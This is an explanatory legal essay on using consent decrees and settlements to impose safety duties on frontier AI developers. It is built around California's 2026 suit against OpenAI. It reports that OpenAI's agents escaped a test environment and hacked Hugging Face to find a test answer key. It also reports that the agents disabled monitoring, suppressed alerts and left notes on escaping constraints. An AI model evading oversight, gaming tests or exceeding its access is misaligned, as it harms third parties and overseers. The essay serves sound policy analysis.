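# Whether consent decrees and negotiated settlements can govern frontier AI developers

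## What a consent decree is and who can obtain one

A consent decree is a settlement of a lawsuit that a court enters as its own judgment. The defendant agrees to do some things or stop doing others, usually for years and usually without admitting that it broke the law. Once a judge signs the decree, its terms have the force of an injunction, a type of court order. If a company disobeys them, the judge can hold it in contempt and fine it or force it to comply. Many US states call this kind of settlement a consent judgment.

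Consent decrees are one kind of negotiated settlement, an agreement in which a company accepts duties to end or avoid a government's case. American and European authorities have reached such settlements with Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Twitter over competition, privacy and security. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face suits that could end the same way. In July 2026, an OpenAI system escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm they blame on its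 chatbot, ChatGPT.

An attorney general, the chief legal officer of a US state, can negotiate a decree in a suit that the state brings. The US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, can do the same in suits they bring. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can also issue its own orders without going to court first. States can act without the federal government. In September 2026, a federal judge approved a settlement between Paramount and 12 states that had sued over its takeover of Warner Bros, according to ABC News' *Judge approves Paramount's settlement with states over Warner buyout* (2026). To get a decree, each of these offices needs a legal claim that the company would rather settle than fight.

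### The instruments, from strongest to weakest

Two documents with identical safety promises can differ greatly in legal force. The table ranks the American instruments from strongest to weakest, then lists the European counterpart unranked.

| Instrument | Who signs | Does a judge approve it? | How long it lasts | What a breach triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent decree | The company and the government that sued | Yes | The term in the decree, often ten years in federal antitrust cases | Contempt, plus any penalties in the decree |
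| FTC consent order | The company and the FTC | No; the commissioners vote | Usually 20 years | A federal suit for a civil penalty per violation |
| Assurance of voluntary compliance | The company and a state attorney general | Depends on the state | Depends on the document | Usually a new suit, in which some states treat the breach as evidence |
| Memorandum of understanding (MOU) | The company and a government | No | Whatever the parties agree | At most, a suit for breach of contract |
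| Company promise | The company alone | No | Until the company changes it | Nothing directly; a deception suit if the promise misled people |
| European commitment decision | The company offers; the European Commission decides | No, though EU courts can review the decision | The period in the decision | A fine, or a reopened case |

According to the FTC's overview of its powers (2025), the commissioners need only "reason to believe" that a company has violated the law to issue a complaint. A company that prefers to settle signs an agreement to a consent order, admits no liability and gives up its right to have a court review the order. If the company later breaks the order, the FTC cannot fine it directly. In a suit to enforce the order, a federal court sets the civil penalty and can also issue injunctions.

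An assurance of voluntary compliance is a document that an attorney general can accept instead of suing, under state consumer protection statutes. Its force varies from state to state. Under the Texas and New York statutes, a breach is prima facie evidence that the company broke the underlying law, which suffices unless the company rebuts it, but the state still has to sue. A memorandum of understanding (MOU), the form that OpenAI's 2025 undertakings to California took, is even weaker, because no statute attaches a consequence to a breach and no court has adopted the terms.

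The least binding commitment is a promise that a company makes on its own, such as a safety framework, which is a developer's written rules for testing models and for deciding which risks stop development or release. The company can rewrite the promise at will. It still has some legal weight, because the FTC treats a material statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and state laws work similarly. Bonta's complaint relies partly on this approach, describing OpenAI's promises about safety and security as deceptive.

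Under Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003 (EUR-Lex, 2009), a company may offer commitments when the European Commission intends to order it to end an infringement of competition law. If the commitments address the Commission's preliminary concerns, the Commission itself can make them binding for a set period and close the case. The usual alternative, according to an OECD paper, is a decision that finds an infringement and can impose a fine. Bellis (2016), in *EU Commitment Decisions*, says commitments are popular because companies avoid a fine and a finding of infringement, and can help design the remedy.

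The Commission can fine companies that break these commitments. In December 2009 it bound Microsoft to its commitment to show Windows users a screen offering rival web browsers. The screen was missing from one version of Windows between May 2011 and July 2012, and in March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, according to Lexgo's *The Commission fines Microsoft €561 million for breaching commitments*.

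### The life of a settlement

A recent merger case shows every stage of a federal decree, including some that governments usually keep private. In January 2024 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed to buy Juniper Networks, a rival maker of wireless networking equipment, for $14 billion. The Justice Department investigated through 2024 and in January 2025 sued to stop the purchase. What happened next is on record because a group of states later forced the parties to hand over documents and testimony, which Judge P. Casey Pitts of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted in the *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026).

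Investigations normally happen in private. The FTC, for example, can investigate by sending a civil investigative demand, which compels a company to produce documents, testify or answer questions in writing. The complaint then states what the company allegedly did wrong, which defines what a settlement has to fix. Sometimes the government files the complaint only after reaching a deal. Collins's *Merger Antitrust Law* lists the complaint among the papers that the Justice Department submits to the court with the proposed decree if it has not already sued.

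The terms a company gets depend on who in the government has authority to sign, and those people may not be the ones who built the case. Bargaining in the HPE case ran from April to June 2025. HPE offered to license some of Juniper's source code, but the department's antitrust lawyers thought this inadequate and asked it to sell a large Juniper business line that included wireless networking. HPE refused and appealed to more senior officials, the department's chief of staff and the acting associate attorney general. Within weeks it had a deal to license the code and sell Instant On, a smaller product line of its own. HPE even sent the department a draft of the statement in which the government explains a settlement to the public. By one official's account, the department changed little of substance beyond removing a promise about prices. Two senior officials who had objected to the terms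 lost their jobs a month later; the department cited insubordination.

The parties filed the settlement on June 27, less than two weeks before the trial date. During the public comment period, twenty state and territorial attorneys general objected, as did members of Congress and former antitrust staff. In response, the parties made two modest changes. They dropped a clause that would have limited how many Juniper employees the buyer of the license could hire, and they gave that buyer an option to extend. Twelve states and the District of Columbia then joined the case to oppose approval and spent almost three months gathering evidence. Pitts refused in January to make the two companies stop integrating while the settlement was under review, and approved it on August 12, 2026, more than thirteen months after the parties filed it.

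After approval, HPE has to send the government monthly affidavits on its compliance while it carries out the sale and the license. Other settlements rely on yearly reports or outside inspectors, and the FTC says it monitors all its orders. If the government finds a breach, it can go back to court. The duties end when the settlement expires, unless the parties or the court have changed its terms.

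### How closely a judge looks

For federal antitrust cases, Congress set the standard of review by statute in the Tunney Act of 1974. The act followed a scandal over the Nixon administration's settlement with the conglomerate ITT, which had reportedly offered to help finance the 1972 Republican convention. Senator John Tunney wanted courts to be "an independent force rather than a rubber stamp." The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2011) sets out the procedure. The government must publish the proposed judgment at least 60 days before it takes effect, explain it in a competitive impact statement, describe the alternatives it actually considered and answer public comments. The defendant must disclose its contacts with federal officials about the deal, except those between its lawyers in the case and the Justice Department. Before approving the judgment, the judge must find that it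 serves the public interest, considering its likely effects, enforcement provisions, duration and any ambiguity in its terms. The judge may, but need not, hear witnesses or let outsiders take part.

In the HPE case, Judge Pitts found that the company had failed to disclose meetings with intelligence and defense officials, and that the government had left out remedies it had considered. These failures did not block the settlement because, in the judge's view, they had caused no prejudice. Daily Journal's *HPE's $14B Juniper acquisition wins federal court approval* quotes Pitts conceding "little doubt" that the merger may lessen competition. The order approved the settlement because the government might have lost at trial, the assets that HPE must sell could help a competitor, and the government could have dropped the case if the court had said no. The last reason applies to almost any settlement,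 since a judge who rejects weak terms cannot make an unwilling government go to trial for better ones. Lawyers interviewed for Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) wondered whether the Tunney Act still has any effect.

Outside antitrust, judges have less guidance when reviewing a proposed decree. The leading case began in October 2011, when the SEC accused Citigroup of misleading investors about a billion-dollar fund and filed a proposed decree the same day. Citigroup had made about $160 million by betting against the fund, and investors had lost more than $700 million. The bank agreed to pay $285 million without admitting the allegations. Judge Jed Rakoff refused to approve the decree without "cold, hard, solid facts". The *Harvard Law Review* comment *SEC v. Citigroup Global Markets, Inc.* traces this history.

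In 2014 the federal appeals court for New York, the Second Circuit, overruled Rakoff and held that a judge should ask whether a decree is fair and reasonable and, if it includes an injunction, whether it would disserve the public interest. The main checks are that the decree is lawful, that its terms are clear, that it resolves the claims in the complaint and that no improper collusion tainted it. Judges no longer assess whether the remedy is adequate. Goodwin's *Second Circuit Chooses Pragmatism* (2014) quotes the court's reasoning: "Trials are primarily about the truth. Consent decrees are primarily about pragmatism." When the case came back, Rakoff (2014), in *SEC v. Citigroup Global Markets Inc*, deferred to the appeals court and approved the decree.

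The *Harvard Law Review* comment agrees that Rakoff had gone too far. Agencies have limited budgets, and companies would settle less often if every settlement required an admission that private plaintiffs could use against them. But the comment argues that the appeals court overcorrected. When the record is sparse, lenient terms may be a judge's only evidence of collusion, and the new test hardly lets the judge consider leniency. The comment proposes that judges compare the penalty with the defendant's gains and the victims' losses, and reject a settlement only when the mismatch is drastic. That seems workable for securities fraud but would be much harder for AI safety, where the loss that matters most may not have happened yet.

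Neither test would apply to a settlement of California's suit against OpenAI. The Tunney Act covers only antitrust judgments that the United States proposes, and *Citigroup* binds federal courts in three northeastern states. Bonta sued in a state court under state law. State judges have their own standards, but anyone negotiating with a frontier developer should assume that nobody will strengthen the terms later.

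### Why a court must keep jurisdiction

Parties can also end a lawsuit by making a private agreement and asking the court only to dismiss the case. This is quicker than a decree, but it carries a risk that the US Supreme Court described in *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life Insurance Company of America* (1994), which FindLaw reproduces. An insurance agent and an insurer settled mid-trial and recited the terms in the judge's chambers. The judge signed an order dismissing the case, which did not mention the settlement. When the two sides later disagreed about the return of some files, the insurer asked the same judge to enforce the agreement, and the judge did so, citing the court's "inherent power."

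The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The lawsuit had ended with the dismissal, and the settlement was a new contract with its own facts. A federal court can enforce such a contract only if its dismissal order includes the terms or states that the court keeps jurisdiction, or if there is an independent basis for federal jurisdiction. Otherwise, a party that wants to enforce the settlement has to file a new lawsuit, normally in state court.

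The rule also covers governments. The Second Circuit applied it to a settlement that the United States signed with private plaintiffs in 1985. The trial judge also signed the agreement, but more than three weeks after dismissing the case, which the appeals court held was too late. Decades afterward, the plaintiffs had to take their claim to a different court. So a government that wants a judge to supervise a developer for years needs to have that supervision written into the order itself.

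### Why both sides settle

A company that settles avoids the risk of a worse order after a defeat. IAPP's *Guide to FTC Privacy Enforcement* (2017) says that FTC consent orders tend to be milder than what the agency would impose after winning, because settling saves the agency time and money and removes the risk of losing. Settling without an admission can also save the company money in later lawsuits. Under the U.S. Code, a final judgment that a company violated federal antitrust law is prima facie evidence in later suits by other plaintiffs, but a consent judgment entered before any testimony is not. A company that expects private suits to follow the government's therefore has a strong incentive to settle before testimony begins.

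Speed may be the strongest attraction of a settlement for governments. The Justice Department settled with the concert company Live Nation in the middle of a trial and let it keep its Ticketmaster subsidiary. State attorneys general continued the case and won a jury verdict. According to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*, the department still defends its deal, arguing that it frees artists and venues much faster than any remedy the states could obtain. The department is defending its own contested deal, but its point about speed also applies to AI, because a remedy that arrives after years of appeals may concern models that nobody uses anymore.

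In a settlement, the public gives up the record a trial would produce. Bonta contends that nobody outside OpenAI knows the true extent of its violations, because the company has not been transparent. A trial might reveal it, but a settlement will do so only if its terms require disclosure.

### What an AI developer could agree to do

Each failure alleged in the California complaint implies a duty that a decree could impose. According to Boone, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models cheat on tasks, deceive the systems that monitor them and attack third parties. A decree could require *testing* for such behavior at fixed points in a model's development, perhaps by outsiders. The Hugging Face attack began with an escape from a test environment, so a decree could also require *containment*, which means isolating powerful models during tests and limiting the credentials and network connections they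 can reach. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, so a decree could require *monitoring of internal use* with controls that the agents cannot alter. A duty to file *incident reports* would require the developer to tell the government within a set time about any loss-of-control incident, in which an AI system acts outside its developer's limits without the developer intending it. The most intrusive duties would govern *release decisions*, by specifying which test results forbid a release or who can veto one.

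OpenAI answers that every major AI lab faces the same problem and that it will keep working with Bonta's office on safety standards for the whole industry, which leaves room for a deal. But all the duties on this list concern conduct over time, and antitrust enforcers have long distrusted conduct remedies. Pitts noted in the HPE order that enforcers under the last three administrations have generally preferred to make companies sell assets, and have complained that conduct remedies resemble regulation and are complicated to administer. Selling assets can resolve a merger case, but a developer cannot sell off the risk that its next model will escape a test environment, so an AI safety decree would have to rely on conduct remedies. Can a government write such duties precisely enough for a judge to enforce, check whether the company is complying, set penalties that exceed what the company gains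 from a breach, and revise the terms as fast as the models change?

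## Finding a legal claim strong enough to make a developer settle

A stronger legal claim can secure stricter settlement terms, because a company compares the terms with what it expects to lose in court. Roughly, it will accept duties that cost it up to *pL* + *c*, where *p* is its chance of losing at trial, *L* is the cost of the judgment if it loses, and *c* is the cost of fighting the case, including the harm from anything the trial reveals. A developer that sees a 20 percent chance of a $500 million judgment, and expects fighting the case to cost $30 million, should refuse terms that cost it more than $130 million. If the government finds a better claim that raises the chance of losing to 60 percent, that limit rises to $330 million.

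The chance of losing a frontier AI case is very hard to estimate because most of the laws that attorneys general can use are decades old and were written for false advertising, polluted rivers and misused charitable gifts. In its suit against OpenAI, California asks a court to apply two of these laws to a loss-of-control incident.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without the filters that stop customers from using its models for dangerous cyber work, according to an August letter to the company from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, in a test environment that should have had no internet access. Hundreds of agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform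 where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answer key to their test.

Hugging Face logged about 17,600 hostile actions between July 9 and July 13 and estimates that the intruders spent two and a half days inside its systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). By California's count, about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and roughly 700 went on to attack.

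OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The states say Hugging Face had detected the intrusion on its own and reported it to the FBI. They also cite press reports of earlier warnings, which bear on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. According to those reports, one agent had left notes on how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints, and earlier tests had found cases where monitoring systems were disconnected. People familiar with OpenAI's training practices said the company often ran several evaluations at once, which produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up.

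California alleges that the agents had been causing trouble elsewhere for months. In May and June they uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public library of code, and made about 17,000 edits to a wiki. Others got into foreign government databases that held health information, and a group of them gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. In August OpenAI said that it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and using much more computing power to monitor its models' written reasoning (Lecher 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*).

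### Deception

The simplest claim against a developer is that it misled people about safety. In an FTC case, the misleading statement must also be material, meaning likely to affect consumers' choices. The attorney general has less to prove under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The practice must be likely to deceive the public, but the state doesn't have to show that anyone relied on it or lost money. Neither kind of case requires proof that the developer meant to mislead anyone.

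In a deception case, a court judges the company against its own promises. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI never put in place the continuous, robust monitoring called for in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The state also says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. A judge can therefore compare what OpenAI did with what it promised, without deciding how much monitoring a frontier developer ought to do.

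The resulting duties can go well beyond correcting the false statement, because courts allow the FTC to "fence in" a company that has deceived people by imposing terms broader than the original violation, as long as they are reasonably related to it. A developer that misdescribed its monitoring could have to build the monitoring it described and prove to an outsider that it works.

OpenAI's best defense is probably that the statements were not material, because someone choosing a chatbot may not care how the company tests unreleased models. The state has tried to anticipate this defense by alleging that the statements misled the wider public as well as customers.

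Deception law also gives developers a reason to promise less. If a company publishes a detailed monitoring plan, prosecutors can check its conduct against each commitment, but they can't prove false a vague statement that it takes safety seriously. After a large deception settlement, lawyers at every other developer would have good reason to soften the wording of its safety framework. Laws that force developers to publish frameworks reduce this problem but don't remove it, since a developer can comply with a loosely worded document.

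### Unfairness

An unfairness claim does not depend on any promise, so a developer cannot escape it by making no promises. Under the test that Congress wrote into the FTC's statute in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. California courts have not settled on a single test, but many similarly weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness.

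The FTC used unfair-practice claims to police data security when no general data security statute existed. It sued the hotel company Wyndham after hackers broke into its computers three times and stole the payment card details of more than 619,000 customers. Wyndham fought the case until a federal appeals court held in 2015 that careless security can be an unfair practice. With little left to contest, the company settled within four months and accepted a 20-year order. No court has yet held that unsafe AI testing can be an unfair practice.

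The avoidance requirement is easy to meet in the Hugging Face incident because the victims did not know that OpenAI was running the tests. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) makes this point when it argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. Injury is harder to show because Hugging Face is a business and the agents were looking for test answers, so a government would have to rely on the word "likely" and argue that worse incidents are coming.

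OpenAI can also point to the benefits of the tests. Without them, a developer would release a model without knowing how well it can hack. An unfairness claim therefore better supports duties about *how* a developer tests, such as containment and monitoring, than a ban on testing dangerous abilities.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as clean air or safe streets. It must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. The remedy is abatement, in which a court orders whoever created the hazard to remove it or pay for its removal. Abatement suits AI safety well because it aims to prevent future harm and can include changes in how a company operates.

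Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends beyond traditional cases such as river pollution. In California, prosecutors won a nuisance case against paint companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing it was dangerous. An appeals court narrowed the judgment in 2017 but upheld the companies' liability for older homes, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly on the grounds that a manufacturer no longer controls a product after selling it.

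That reasoning would not help OpenAI much in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had sold nothing to anyone and was running the agents itself, on its own computers, when they attacked. The better defense is that the attack did not affect a considerable number of people. California responds that any product or service that relies on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk in a future incident. The nuisance claim may depend on whether a judge accepts a risk that broad in place of harm that has already happened.

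Florida's nuisance claim against OpenAI looks weaker on control, because millions of people use ChatGPT in ways that the company cannot supervise. Florida brought ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and deceptive practices, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Such a claim may increase the pressure to settle even if it is unlikely to succeed, because the person who decides whether to settle has their own money at stake.

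### Charities and AI safety statutes

California's first agreement with OpenAI came from the state's authority over charities, not from any of these claims. State attorneys general supervise charities and can act when one stops using its assets for its stated purpose. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so it needed to satisfy the states where it was based and incorporated before it could restructure. Bonta's office investigated and negotiated for a year and a half. According to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the office secured concessions on charitable assets, a commitment to put safety first and a promise to stay in California. The safety terms went into the memorandum of understanding.

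California Attorney General Rob Bonta had a lot of influence over OpenAI for a limited time because the company wanted to close a transaction that the state could hold up. He did not have to prove that OpenAI had hurt or misled anyone. The method works poorly on other developers, since Google and Meta have no charitable mission for a state to protect.

The last possible claim is breach of a statute written for AI. Under California's SB 53, for example, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework. Such a claim is clearer than one for nuisance and avoids the argument about materiality, but it has the same weakness as a deception claim, because the developer writes the framework. The cover page of California's complaint does not cite SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" practices,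 which lets the state base a claim on a breach of almost any other law.

### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business, in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and without proper oversight. He also blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

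Bonta's strongest fact may be that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That makes it difficult to present the Hugging Face attack as a freak accident. But the figure is hard to interpret because a loss of control could mean anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to another attack on an outside company. The state says OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents.

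A large part of the case concerns OpenAI's response to an investigative subpoena that Bonta's office served on September 30. The office says that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply." *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state received public information, company blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state sued less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena, and a judge can now order OpenAI to produce documents. The state would be unwise to settle before it has them, because it cannot write duties to prevent another incident without knowing what went wrong in 80 earlier ones.

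The state wants an injunction, abatement of the nuisance, surrender of profits and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 losses of control counts as one violation, the two defendants would owe only $400,000 in penalties between them. Counting every hostile action against Hugging Face would raise the total to $88 million, which a company of OpenAI's size could still afford.

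Penalties for deception can add up to more, because a judge can count each misleading message as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. OpenAI probably has more to fear from an injunction. It paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and resumed on October 1. A court order that stopped training for several months could cost it far more than any of these penalties, so the state's bargaining power over safety duties comes from the threat of such an order.

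OpenAI complains that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. It also points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July and to a new framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions, Boone reports. The first point has some support. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to Johnson. If OpenAI's precautions were normal for the industry, a judge may hesitate to call them unreasonable. But the same argument hurts OpenAI on foreseeability, because if every lab had identified the danger, OpenAI should have expected it too.

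As of early December 2026, no court had ruled on any of the allegations, and neither side had announced settlement talks. Bonta wrote in a November 22 newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags," according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### Other states and the FTC

OpenAI cannot end its legal trouble by settling with California alone. The August 3 letter came from the attorneys general of 15 states, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania. All 15 are Republicans, while Bonta is a Democrat. They wrote that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, told it to preserve 11 categories of documents, and demanded that it protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it shows it can run them "in a controlled and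 responsible way."

A letter cannot compel anything, but this demand already resembles a clause in a decree, because it would have the developer stop testing until it proves that resuming is safe. The demand is flawed as a safety measure because developers use those tests to find out what their models can do. Alabama followed three weeks later with a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

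In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency is seeking documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards as part of an investigation that began in the summer. Including Anthropic weakens the complaint that governments are picking on one company, and an FTC settlement would apply nationwide. But the FTC generally cannot collect civil penalties for a first deceptive or unfair practice, only for breaking an order or a specific rule, so a developer that has never been under an FTC order faces less financial risk from the FTC than in California.

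In September, a public interest law nonprofit also sued OpenAI in California state court, arguing that the company knew its agents were running amok before the Hugging Face attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property to sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Still, the more private suits OpenAI faces, the more it gains from a state settlement in which it admits nothing.

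### How far a settlement can go beyond the claim

A weak claim does not strictly limit what a company can agree to. The leading case is *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1986. An association of Black and Hispanic firefighters had sued Cleveland over discrimination in promotions, and the city agreed to a decree that reserved some promotions for minority candidates. The firefighters' union, which had joined the case, objected that civil rights law barred judges from ordering promotions for people who had not personally suffered discrimination, and that judges therefore could not approve a decree granting such promotions either.

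The court rejected this by six votes to three. The duties in a decree come from the parties' agreement, so a decree may provide "broader relief than the court could have awarded after a trial." For example, a judge who found that OpenAI had deceived the public might hesitate to appoint engineers to inspect its systems. But if OpenAI agreed to the inspections in a decree, the judge could enforce them.

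The court also set limits. A decree must resolve a dispute that the court has the power to hear, stay within the general scope of the case as the complaint presents it, and further the aims of the law on which the complaint relies. It cannot impose duties on people who have not agreed to them or require anyone to break the law. The union could not veto Cleveland's deal, but the deal did not bind the union or extinguish its claims.

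Under these limits, duties on containment, monitoring and incident reports would fit California's complaint easily, because Bonta alleges failures in all three. A rule on when OpenAI may release a model to the public would be harder to justify, because the complaint is mainly about tests that go wrong before release, and the state itself says that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models that it removes during experiments. The state could still argue for such a rule, since it also alleges that unsafe development exposes the public to greater risks later. An attorney general who wants control over releases would do better to include release decisions in the complaint from the start.

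*Local No. 93* is a federal decision, and Bonta sued in state court. California judges also enter judgments the parties have agreed on, but the state's Supreme Court has held that judges may reject terms that violate public policy or incorporate a mistaken rule of law. In either system, the state can get more than the law allows a judge to order after a trial only if OpenAI consents, and OpenAI's lawyers will know that when they negotiate.

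### The objection that prosecutors are making policy

If a settlement can contain duties that no legislature has imposed and no court could order, then an attorney general and a company's lawyers can write AI policy in private. Critics call this "regulation by settlement," which is also the title of a 2017 article by the legal scholar Matthew Turk. To make a rule, an agency normally has to publish a draft, take comments and defend the result in court. It can skip these steps by settling with one company, and the rest of the industry will read the settlement and adjust.

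Gus Hurwitz, another legal scholar, made a related objection to the FTC's approach in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (2016). Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog had argued two years earlier that the FTC's privacy settlements work like common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case, because companies' lawyers study them as precedents. Hurwitz replied that the resemblance is superficial. Judges decide disputes that other people bring to them, hear both sides, give reasons and face appeal, whereas the FTC chooses its own targets. Because nearly all of those targets settle, courts rarely check whether the FTC's reading of the law is right. Other companies have to guess what the law requires from agreements they had no part in.

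Defenders point out that legislatures wrote these laws broadly because they could not list every unfair practice in advance. Legislatures can also take the power back, as Congress partly did in 1994 when it put limits on unfairness into the statute. Most state attorneys general, including Bonta, answer to voters. And a settlement is sometimes the only safety rule available. "Congress hasn't put basic protections in place, and we can't wait," said North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, who helps lead a bipartisan task force on AI, as quoted in Law360's *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers*. Critics could read that statement as an admission that attorneys general are doing Congress's job.

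A company's consent is a weaker defense of a settlement than it sounds, because the company may agree to a duty when fighting would cost more, even if it would probably have won. OpenAI's offer to work with Bonta's office on safety standards for the entire industry is also closer than an ordinary settlement to what Turk and Hurwitz worry about, because neither OpenAI's competitors nor the public would take part in those discussions.

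The objection is much weaker when a settlement holds a developer to something it has already promised. OpenAI can hardly claim surprise if it has to carry out the monitoring in its own framework, and requiring that monitoring takes no new policy. An attorney general needs more backing from a legislature as the terms move further from the alleged wrong, toward vetoes over releases or limits on what a company may build.

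## Writing duties that a court can enforce

A company and the government can both accept a promise of "adequate safeguards" while meaning different things by it, and the disagreement comes out only when the government tries to enforce the promise. Doubt about its meaning then helps the company. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen*, a 2019 bankruptcy case, the US Supreme Court said that judges should not use civil contempt where there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the conduct was wrongful.

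Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d), reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, is meant to prevent such doubt. It requires every federal injunction to state its terms specifically and describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must do or stop doing, "and not by referring to the complaint or other document." California's courts, where Bonta sued OpenAI, have a similar requirement in their case law.

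A federal judge could refuse to enforce a settlement clause saying that OpenAI "shall follow its Preparedness Framework" because of the ban on referring to other documents. OpenAI could also change what the clause requires by editing the framework. Copying the commitments into the order word for word is safer.

Appeals courts apply the rule even to words that sound clear. A court ordered a Texas university to "preserve" several women's teams it wanted to cut while a lawsuit was pending, and the Fifth Circuit held that the order was not specific enough. In a software dispute, the Federal Circuit (2022) threw out part of an injunction because it was unclear whether it stopped the defendant, Topcon, from using two of its own programs. An order about AI models can fail the same way if it does not make clear which systems it covers.

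### LabMD and the word "reasonable"

The leading case on vague duties for technology is the Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD v Fed Trade Commission* (2018). LabMD was a small cancer-testing laboratory. Someone had installed LimeWire, a file-sharing program, on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. According to Judge Gerald Tjoflat's opinion for the court, the program exposed a file with the names, Social Security numbers and other details of 9,300 people from July 2007 to May 2008. The FTC ordered LabMD to maintain a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. LabMD fought the order, even though it had gone out of business.

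The court assumed that LabMD's security had been unfair to consumers and still struck down the order. Tjoflat explained why by imagining an attempt to enforce it. The FTC tells a judge that LabMD failed to adopt some measure, *x*, so its program is not reasonably designed. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program does not need *x*, and an equally qualified FTC expert disagrees. Nothing in the order helps the judge choose between them, so the FTC cannot prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, the standard for contempt. If the judge orders LabMD to adopt *x* anyway, the FTC can return to ask for *y* and then *z*, until the judge is running the company's security.

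A narrower order would have survived. Tjoflat wrote that the FTC could have alleged only the LimeWire installation and ordered LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized programs.

The decision binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and lawyers disagree about its reach. Within days, Hartzog (2018) called it narrow and "far from crippling" for the FTC. Inside Privacy's *Eleventh Circuit LabMD Decision Potentially Limits FTC's Remedial Powers* pointed out that the court had not discussed the FTC's long-standing power to fence companies in with orders broader than the original violation. Negotiators in any jurisdiction can still use Tjoflat's imaginary hearing. Before signing a clause, both sides can ask what two honest experts would disagree about and settle that point in the text.

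The FTC heeded the warning in seven data security orders announced in 2019, including one with the credit bureau Equifax. It required specific safeguards against the failures described in each complaint, such as encryption, access controls and yearly employee training. It also put stricter demands on outside assessors and made senior officers certify compliance every year.

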